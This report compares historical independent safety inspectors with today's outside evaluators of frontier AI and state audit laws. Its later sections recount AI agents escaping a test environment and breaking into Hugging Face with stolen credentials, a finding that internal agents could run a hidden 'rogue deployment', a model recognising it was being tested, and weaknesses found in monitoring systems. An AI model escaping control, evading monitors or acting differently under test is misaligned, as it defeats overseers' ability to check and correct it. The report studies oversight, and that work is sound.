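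Parliament passed the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* 79 days after the accident. The Board could now order companies to adopt three measures that the inspectors had recommended for years:

- the block system, which keeps a train out of a section of track until the previous train has left it;
- interlocking, which prevents signals and points from being set in conflict;
- continuous brakes on passenger trains, which apply themselves if the train comes apart.

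The Board had to hear the companies first, and it could take any that disobeyed to a special railway court. Companies could borrow to pay for the work.

The Board therefore gained the power to order these basic precautions on working lines 49 years after the first inspectors were appointed. The inspectors had some influence in the meantime, and Warburton notes that many companies had adopted the three measures on at least part of their lines before the law required it. Perri 6 and Heims (2024), in *The Board of Trade and the regulatory state*, judge that the inspectors were highly independent in practice by about the 1860s, although no law protected them from ministers. They also argue that the inspectors' decisions gradually became rules, because companies expected the Board to treat similar cases alike. The inspectors had the most influence over new lines, which the Board could refuse to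 let open, whereas the company at the junction near Warrington ignored an inspector for five years.

### An air accident inspector in the War Office

The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) traces its origin to 1915, when Captain George Cockburn became Britain's first Inspector of Accidents. He investigated crashes in the Royal Flying Corps, the army's air service. Aviation Week's *U.K. Air Crash Detectives* calls him independent and says that he reported directly to the director general of military aeronautics in the War Office. This kept him independent of the squadrons whose crashes he studied, but the director general was in charge of the army's flying, so by the five tests Cockburn was an internal investigator.

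Britain had an inspector for civil air accidents before its first regular airline services began in 1919. In 1918 the Air Ministry set up a civil aviation department and attached the inspector to it, with responsibility for both civil and military accidents, according to The National Archives' *Civil Air Accidents*. The inspector had previously belonged to a department that flew aircraft. The new department's ministry also promoted flying, and was soon subsidising airlines.

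Britain has never fully separated its accident investigator from its transport department, the way the US Congress did in 1975. The branch is now an independent unit within the Department for Transport, and its chief inspector reports directly to the Secretary of State (AAIB's *About us*). Further separation might not add much, since a different body, the Civil Aviation Authority, regulates airline safety. But Britain had an investigator 11 years before the United States did, and the American one ended up with more legal independence. An early start evidently doesn't guarantee full independence, and it may even reduce the pressure for it, though one comparison isn't enough to establish that.

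### Genetic engineering before the first product

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Other scientists objected, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 researchers in California had a simple way to join DNA from different organisms and copy the combined molecule, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria.

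In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues, including the two leading inventors of recombinant DNA cloning, published a letter asking scientists worldwide to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they lacked. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

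In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide how research on recombinant DNA could safely resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. These included physical precautions, such as sealed laboratories, and biological ones, such as using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines based on this approach. They set four levels of laboratory containment and prohibited the most worrying experiments. Eli Lilly began selling human insulin made by engineered bacteria in 1982.

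Oversight came remarkably quickly, but NIH was judging the safety of research it existed to support. Its advisory committee at first consisted almost entirely of scientists, and each university's own committee did most of the local checking. NIH had a conflict of interest similar to the Atomic Energy Commission's, although its budget did not depend on the success of any one reactor or company.

NIH could enforce its guidelines on recombinant DNA research only by withholding grants, so companies using private funds could choose whether to comply. In 1977 Congress considered bills that would have covered everyone, but they failed after many scientists lobbied against them. That same year the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, made the guidelines binding on all such research within its limits. In 1978 Britain used a general workplace safety law from 1974 to require companies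 as well as universities to notify the authorities of their experiments. The gap in the American rules therefore came from making a funder the overseer, not from any difficulty in regulating private laboratories.

NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1979, as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were less dangerous than the scientists had feared. Nobody knows how many accidents the precautions prevented, if any. The episode is a counterexample to one objection to acting early, that rules written in ignorance will last long after people know better. NIH could change the rules within three years because they were an agency's guidelines and not a statute, whereas Congress took 38 years to amend its ban on cancer-causing food additives.

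### The embryology authority

Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe developed IVF in Britain without government backing. The Medical Research Council, the country's main public funder of medical research, refused their funding application in 1971, and they relied on private money. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in July 1978.

The government did not appoint a committee on the subject until 1982. The committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, reported in 1984. It proposed a licensing authority created by law and a ban on keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that is the first sign of where the body will form. Inspectors could check a limit set in days even if embryologists disagreed about when an embryo begins to matter morally.

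In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in favour of a bill by Enoch Powell that would have prohibited research on human embryos, but the bill later ran out of time. The next month the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, which inspected clinics and approved research projects. Its members included people from outside medicine, but one of its sponsors funded research and the other was the doctors' professional body. It had no legal power to stop a clinic that refused to cooperate.

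In April 1990 the House of Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow embryo research under licence. The voluntary licensing body had by then spent five years showing that licensing could work, which may have helped, but scientists and patients had also campaigned hard. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority took over licensing in August 1991. Creating an embryo outside the body without a licence from the Authority became a crime, whether the work was publicly or privately funded.

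The 1990 act limited the influence of the professions more carefully than any earlier arrangement. The chair and deputy chair could not be doctors, people who had worked with human embryos, or people who had helped decide funding for embryo research. People from those groups had to make up at least a third of the other members but fewer than half. The authority therefore had enough experts to understand an application, but they could not outvote everyone else. Ministers still appointed the members and could remove any they considered unfit.

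Voluntary licensing began seven years after Louise Brown's birth, and the statutory authority began 13 years after it. Counting from 1969, when Edwards and his colleagues reported fertilising human eggs in the laboratory, the delays were 16 and 22 years.

### How the four overseers score

Only one of the four, the embryology authority, clearly passes most of the five tests. The scores in each column are for the year at the top.

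| Test | Railways, 1840 | Air accidents, 1915 | Recombinant DNA, 1976 | Embryos, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | Partly: a ministry chose, but could not pick recent railway officers | No: an army post | Partly: the funder chose its advisers | Mostly: ministers chose, within legal limits |
| Pay | Yes: public money | No: the army, which flew the aircraft | Yes: public money | Mostly: a public grant and compulsory fees |
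| No promoting parent | Partly: a commerce department | No | No | Yes |
| Access to evidence | Partly: entry to railways, but no power to summon witnesses | Unclear | Partly: mainly through universities' own committees | Yes: inspection of licensed premises |
| Publication | Partly: the Board of Trade decided | Unclear | Mostly: public rules and open meetings | Mostly: free to publish, except about patients |

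The railway inspectors score better in the table than they performed in practice, because none of the five tests covers whether an examiner can make anyone act on its findings. An examiner can be reasonably independent and still be unable to make a company fix a dangerous junction.

### Which conditions helped

The best-supported explanation for early oversight is that the industry depended on the state. A British railway company needed its own act of Parliament before it laid any track, usually so that it could take the land for its line. A mill owner could install a boiler without permission, and a parliamentary committee rejected compulsory inspection of factory boilers as late as 1871. The comparison is useful because both industries used steam in the same country, but it is imperfect because railways carried the public while factory boilers mostly endangered workers and neighbours.

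Recombinant DNA is a closer comparison because the same experiment was subject to the NIH rules at a university but not at a company. This is strong evidence about whom oversight covers, but not about how soon it arrives. The embryo case is evidence against the idea that early oversight requires state support, because IVF began with private money. American railways show that requiring government permission is not enough to bring early oversight. They needed state charters, but Congress did not pass a safety appliances act for them until 1893.

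State support best explains early oversight, but it also makes independence harder, which may help explain why independent oversight comes later. A government that pays for a technology can attach safety conditions from the start, but it usually wants the technology to succeed. The army's aircraft, NIH's grants and American nuclear power all fit this pattern. Nuclear power was licensed early but got an independent regulator much later.

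Early oversight is probably easier when there are few people to regulate, but there is little evidence for this. Berg could reach most of the relevant laboratories with a letter, and a pause is easier to keep when everyone would know who broke it. But being in a small field doesn't give anyone a reason to seek agreement. American aviation had a single scheduled airline in 1914 and no federal oversight until 1926.

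Scientists raised the alarm in only one of the four cases. In the embryo debate the pressure came largely from people who objected to the research, and the scientists organised to defend it. The Franklin Institute's long wait for an adequate boiler law showed that an expert warning isn't enough by itself. Unlike the Institute, Berg's group could stop the dangerous work before any government acted, because its members and their colleagues were doing that work themselves.

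Whether an existing model makes oversight come sooner is mostly a guess. The embryology authority could build on the voluntary body's six years of inspections, and British rules on recombinant DNA used an existing workplace safety law. Perri 6 and Heims doubt that railway inspection was copied from factory inspection, though it looks as if it was. Part of their reasoning is that railway inspectors were at work first, which is hard to reconcile with their own dates of 1833 for the factory inspectors and 1840 for the Railway Department. Cockburn's post had no obvious predecessor.

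The two modern cases suggest another condition, the threat of a ban. Cambridge's city council halted some recombinant DNA work in 1976 while it studied the risks, and Powell's bill came close to ending embryo research in Britain. Scientists who might lose the right to do their research had good reason to accept inspection. Because both cases were chosen for their early oversight, they cannot show how often such a threat leads to inspection rather than a ban or no action. In the United States, similar objections to embryo research led the federal government to withhold funding, and private IVF clinics continued to operate without a national licensing authority.

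## Who evaluates frontier AI models, and on whose terms

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let a small group called ARC Evals test whether the model could act on its own, for example by getting money or copying itself to other computers. No law required the test. Outside testing of AI therefore began about as early in the technology's development as safety rules did for genetic engineering, and like those rules, it depended on the cooperation of the people whose work it covered.

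ARC Evals, now METR, did not test the final version of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks), which can reveal abilities that ordinary use doesn't. The group said it would need to do both to judge the model's risks reliably. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the group described its early work with AI companies as informal pilots and asked people not to call them audits.

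In December 2023 the group became a separate nonprofit called METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, according to METR's *Updates*. A month earlier, Britain and the United States had each announced a government institute to test advanced AI. These are now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Other evaluators include Apollo Research, which started in 2023 and looks for signs that models deceive people, and commercial firms such as Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities.

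### Who chooses the evaluator

Developers usually evaluate their own frontier models. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write that frontier developers largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns. METR and Apollo need a company's invitation to test an unreleased model, and a commercial firm needs a contract. The two government institutes are more secure because no company can dismiss their staff, but they have also relied on voluntary agreements for early access to models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed such agreements with the American institute in August 2024.

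Anyone can test a model once it is on sale or available to download, as CAISI did in 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But these tests happen after the developer has decided to release the model, and testers learn little about how the developer uses AI internally.

A developer can drop an evaluator it dislikes by not inviting it back. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it could probably survive losing one of them, but it could not get that company's unreleased models from anyone else. When researchers randomly assigned auditors to polluting plants in Gujarat, the plants could no longer drop auditors they disliked, but nobody assigns evaluators to AI companies.

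In September 2026, after AI agents broke into outside computer systems, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to this, and a company can also end a unilateral commitment on its own. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Anthropic and other companies also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

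The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. It was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others. Although these choices are mostly sensible, Anthropic made all of them itself.

### Who pays

METR reports that it depends on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, including those it evaluates. It also refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. Its supporters include charitable foundations, wealthy individuals and AISI, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European Union's AI Office. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months.

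METR gets a lot of free access to the companies' models, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A company that withdrew this free access would raise METR's costs, though with $71 million METR could presumably buy much of what it needs. Donors may also have preferences. Many probably support METR because they worry about AI, and an evaluator that never found anything worrying might struggle to raise money, but that pressure would push METR towards harsher reports.

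Taxpayers fund the two government institutes, while commercial evaluators depend on customers, who are often the developers. OpenAI has said that it offers its outside assessors payment or free model use whatever they conclude, and that some decline the money. This offer covers Apollo, which has tested several OpenAI models. Paying the same fee for good and bad results removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but the evaluator may still want to be hired again. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that some evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for their own work, including rules on when to withdraw from a job and on pay that depends on results.

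Accenture has a different conflict of interest. Anthropic says that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. But in December 2025, it announced a multi-year partnership in which the two companies would form an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, Anthropic's model (Anthropic, 2025). It also said that they would jointly invest in a centre at Accenture to design new products for clients. Less than a year later, the two companies set up what Kalkar and colleagues call a full-service evaluation practice.

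Accenture's yearly revenue is around $70 billion, so it could easily survive without Anthropic and may well meet the company's standard. But that standard overlooks the fact that Accenture sells services built on Claude, which would be harder to sell if it reported that Claude was unsafe. Accenture mostly sells Claude to other companies, whereas Enron's auditor sold advice to Enron itself. Even so, a ban on joint business, like the one on auditors' consulting, would be a reasonable rule for AI evaluators.

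### Which evaluators belong to a promoter

The nonprofits do best on this test, and CAISI does worst. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency whose mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness. The department gave CAISI its present name in June 2025, dropping the word "safety", and announced new duties for it. CAISI would be the industry's main contact in government for testing, and would assess commercial models for national security risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would also oppose what the department considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology.

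CAISI's role is close to a dual mandate, but falls short mainly because CAISI does not regulate anyone and, unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, has had no power to grant or refuse licences. The risk is that it will test more carefully for dangers the administration cares about, such as foreign models, than for others. The Commerce Department was in a similar position in 1926, when Congress told it to investigate air crashes as part of promoting aviation.

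The stated mission of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. It has no duty to promote the industry, but it belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which wants more AI companies and more use of AI in Britain. In February 2025 the department renamed the institute, replacing "safety" with "security", and in the same announcement disclosed an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services. AISI is not a regulator, and it leaves decisions about releasing a model to the developer.

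### What evaluators see, and for how long

Most outside evaluators have tested models by sending them questions and tasks over the internet, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). This can show whether a model knows how to make a weapon, but not whether a company would notice if its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) started to misbehave.

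Evaluators also complain of very short deadlines. In early 2026 Apollo ended its tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 without giving a formal assessment. The model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and Apollo thought designing experiments to get around this would take too long. The British and American institutes also warned of limited time when they published joint tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models in late 2024.

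METR's access has improved since 2023. When it reviewed Anthropic's risk report in 2025, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed important employees. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI by June 2026. It concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without any human knowing.

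In 2026 evaluators also began working with companies' live internal systems. The table covers four such projects. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, studies ways to control AI.

| Company and date | Evaluators and time | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | One METR employee for three weeks | Part of the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents |
| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | METR and Redwood for six days on site | The agents that broke into Hugging Face |
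| Anthropic, August–October 2026 | METR, equal to about 2.5 full-time staff, for 11 weeks | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research |
| OpenAI, published October 2026 | One METR and one Redwood employee for three weeks | OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaving agents |

Both tests of monitoring systems revealed new weaknesses, which is good evidence that employee-like access is useful. The Hugging Face investigation shows the limits of that access. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

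Companies have some good reasons to restrict access. In 2026, attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models. They later probed its computer systems, though METR believes they saw nothing sensitive. METR (2026) describes precautions that include six levels of confidentiality. Information about unreleased models goes only to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on a company's premises can be safer than working remotely, because the company can supervise evaluators and limit what they take away.

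An evaluator may also have to judge its own part in a failure. After the OpenAI break-in, Anthropic reviewed its tests of hacking ability and found transcripts suggesting that its models might have reached the internet. It stopped all such tests that day, according to IT Brief New Zealand, and planned tighter controls on test environments run by outside firms. Irregular, its partner in those tests, began its own investigation. Irregular may have investigated honestly, but it was in a position like that of the Bureau of Air Commerce in 1935, which judged whether its own radio beacon had contributed to a crash.

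### Who can block publication

The terms on which METR evaluates models have moved from secrecy in 2023 to something closer to negotiated editing. After reviewing a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Claude automating research with catastrophic results was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, and explained how the two differed.

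The company being reviewed could still have a veto. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) that Anthropic had the right to block their review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the three reviewers, all METR staff, made only minor changes after its comments. An unused veto can still affect a report, because writers who know about it may soften a criticism before the company sees it. METR had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced its new arrangements, and it expected different terms in future.

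In METR's next two reports on Anthropic, the company could remove only information that was not already public. METR could say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Charnock and colleagues go further, proposing that developers be allowed to remove only sensitive information, narrowly defined, and that evaluators publish a detailed report at least every three months.

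The government institutes decide what to release, but they don't publish everything. AISI said in 2024 that it would publish a selection of its results and leave out proprietary or security-sensitive information. This arrangement protects AISI from a company's veto better than METR's terms protect METR, but it leaves the choice with a government that may have its own reasons to withhold results.

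### A finding without its best evidence

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. This was the largest embedded assessment so far, and it tested how well these publication terms work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and received no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models, which METR needed mostly for data analysis. Anthropic also shared data on model training, computing power and benchmark scores for unreleased models, according to an extract in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

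METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models rose on the index in the two periods:

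speed-up = (yearly gain since October 2025) ÷ (yearly gain from March 2024 to October 2025) ≈ 1.9

The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may therefore have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

On this evidence alone, a reader could reasonably believe that progress had barely accelerated or had almost tripled. METR had seen stronger evidence, but it disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

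Anthropic's reason is plausible, because if rapid progress is dangerous, publishing how to achieve it could make the danger worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator might therefore have interpreted it differently, and outsiders cannot check METR's interpretation against the evidence.

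One reason to trust METR's conclusion is that it surprised some people there. Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a member of METR's technical staff, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This is evidence against the worry that METR finds whatever its donors fear. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the conclusion as the judgement of most, though not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

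The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up research significantly but had less than doubled its pace. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up, adding that the true figure was more likely lower but could plausibly be higher. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

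In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones, so it is unclear whether METR's review influenced the decision.

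Without METR, the public would have had only Anthropic's more reassuring wording. It now has a better estimate, but not enough evidence to check it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the full report, which would at least let someone Anthropic had not chosen review the evidence too.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on a company's employees to explain what they are looking at. On 1 October 2026, it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, which raised the question of what employees can safely tell evaluators. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for its own inquiry. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

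OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the details. It also did not connect the dismissals with METR or the break-in, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

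The researchers gave separate explanations:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting work and had not removed it when she asked.
- Balesni said he believed all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. Their joint letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material with people at other companies.

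In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The three denied leaking a story about one of the company's models to the press. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators less access.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Korbak may have shared something without permission, and a company that opens its systems to outsiders needs rules about this. But OpenAI has not said publicly what he did, so the employees who still work with evaluators can't tell which conversations might get them fired. They have good reason to answer METR's questions narrowly or pass them to a lawyer, so METR could learn less even if it keeps all its formal access.

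METR cannot make OpenAI's staff answer its questions, and it cannot protect those who do. When Jay Mount accused the Bureau of Air Commerce of dismissing him for talking to the Senate, the Senate could at least question his former superior in public.

OpenAI did not immediately stop outside scrutiny. On 22 October METR published the results of the three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring system, including the weaknesses that METR and Redwood had found. A more useful safeguard would be for OpenAI and its evaluators to agree in advance on a written rule stating what employees may tell an evaluator and who decides in doubtful cases. With such a rule, OpenAI could have pointed to the part it believed Korbak had broken, or Korbak could have shown that he had followed it.

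## Laws that call for independent AI audits

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, it will require large developers to have an audit every year, which the voluntary arrangements with METR and other evaluators could not guarantee. But each developer will choose and pay its own auditor, and the auditor won't have to test any models.

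### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rule to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

From 1 January 2028, each of them must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

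The plan must cover ten topics, including cybersecurity, the use of outside assessors and the dangers of models that the company uses only internally. The act doesn't set a minimum standard for any of them. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the plan, so a company can pass easily by promising little. Because missing one ambitious promise can make a company fail, a cautious lawyer has a reason to cut promises from the plan.

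The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk could push an audit further, because the auditor must check compliance with the whole section of the act that contains it. Checking such a statement properly seems to require looking at evidence about the models. But the act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and an auditor who wanted to do less work could probably stop after finding that a statement met that standard.

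The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, the first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A bad audit does not give anyone the power to stop a model.

### How a hired auditor can count as independent

The Illinois act has two main rules on independence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a "financial interest" in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result.

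The act does not define "financial interest". The term can't include the audit fee, because the act's next sentence allows the fee, so it presumably means shares, loans and similar stakes. An auditor that owns no part of a developer could therefore collect a large fixed fee from it every year and still count as independent.

The developer could also replace that auditor the next year, so the auditor would have the same reason Enron's had to keep its client happy. Illinois has adopted none of the safeguards Congress added after Enron's collapse, such as a board to inspect auditors, so its rules for AI auditors are weaker than the federal rules for financial auditors.

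The undefined term could also cause trouble soon. If Accenture audited Anthropic, for example, a court might have to decide whether their joint business group is a financial interest or ordinary business between two companies.

### Laws that leave audits voluntary

California began by regulating the auditors. The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which the state designates as competent to assess AI risks. Kalkar and colleagues write that would-be IVOs must receive their designation by 2028, but the deadline applies to the agency's criteria, so the first designation could come later.

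An IVO may accept market-rate fees from a company it assesses if the fees don't depend on the result. It must have no "operational or management dependence" on that company. That phrase omits financial dependence, but the agency must consider whether an IVO keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgement. The agency can develop procedures for removing an IVO that has a conflict of interest or misrepresents its work, a protection Illinois lacks.

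But SB 813 explicitly does not require any developer to use an IVO. The main incentive to use one is that a company sued over harm from its AI can show the court that it was audited, which the law treats as relevant but not conclusive evidence. According to the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards. The final law has working groups instead, and their members must include engineers from competing AI companies.

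A companion law creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). After that, anyone selling the audits the law covers must be registered. Registered auditors may not accept an audit if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.

The register's rule on changing jobs weakened as the bill moved through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from working for the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. Under certain conditions, licensed accountants are also exempt from some of the independence rules, presumably because their profession already has its own.

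Connecticut approved a pilot scheme in May 2026. Kalkar and colleagues report that the state can select up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against standards it sets. Companies take part voluntarily and may be able to use the result as evidence in a civil case. Virginia has ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill from December 2025 would create a voluntary licence.

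These schemes could be useful preparation, because a state that later requires audits will need a list of people who can do them. Until audits are required, a company with something to hide can choose not to apply.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act (2024) placed duties on developers of general-purpose models from August 2025, and the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to meet them. Companies that sign the code agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks, in addition to running their own tests.

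The code lets a company skip the outside tests if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not find one. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a reluctant company would probably try it first. Signing the code is also voluntary, and Meta declined.

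Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate AI models or appoint independent experts to do it. This is the strongest arrangement now in force, because the developer cannot choose the experts. The Commission can use this power when it thinks the information a company has provided is inadequate or when it suspects a serious risk, so the process is closer to an investigation than a yearly inspection.

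### The Massachusetts proposal

The strictest American measure is in an economic development bill that the Massachusetts Senate passed on 24 July 2026. It would require an outside evaluation of the models' risks at least every 120 days and a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois.

The amendment in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) would give evaluators access to a developer's most capable models and require the developer to give reasonable answers to their questions. The evaluators would assess each type of catastrophic risk, examine whether the models can automate AI research, and state whether they disagree with the developer's own risk report. METR did much the same for Anthropic in 2026, at the company's invitation.

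The evaluator could have no "financial, operational or management dependence" on the developer, a phrase that includes the word California left out. Before starting work, it would have to certify its independence to the attorney general and disclose its funding and its other recent work for the company. The developer could pay the evaluator only if the state had not arranged another source of money, such as a pooled fund.

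Financial dependence is a better test of an auditor's independence than financial interest, although it favours large firms. A consulting company with thousands of clients does not depend on any one of them, while a small specialist might get half its income from one developer. Paying auditors from a pooled fund would help the specialist more than any definition of independence.

Anthropic supports the Massachusetts proposal and OpenAI opposes it. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants other states to follow Illinois and warns that frequent reviews would delay models that could defend against cyberattacks. OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

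Comparing the Illinois audit to a car inspection is too generous, because the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own procedures, whereas a car inspector tests the car's brakes. The worry about delay isn't very convincing either, since the amendment does not require developers to wait for an evaluation before a release, and the state could not use the findings to halt development. Frequent evaluations would still take up time that employees might otherwise spend on defences.

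A better objection is that nobody has settled how to do these audits. Two technology trade associations, CCIA and SIIA (2026), raised "significant practical and implementation concerns" about a Massachusetts House bill's audit requirement, which called for "generally accepted auditing standards". Illinois uses the same phrase. Accountants have such standards, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very difficult to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to. Congress made a similar mistake in 1838 when it ordered a "thorough examination" of steamboat boilers without specifying a test. The Massachusetts amendment at least requires the attorney general to publish standards for evaluators' qualifications.

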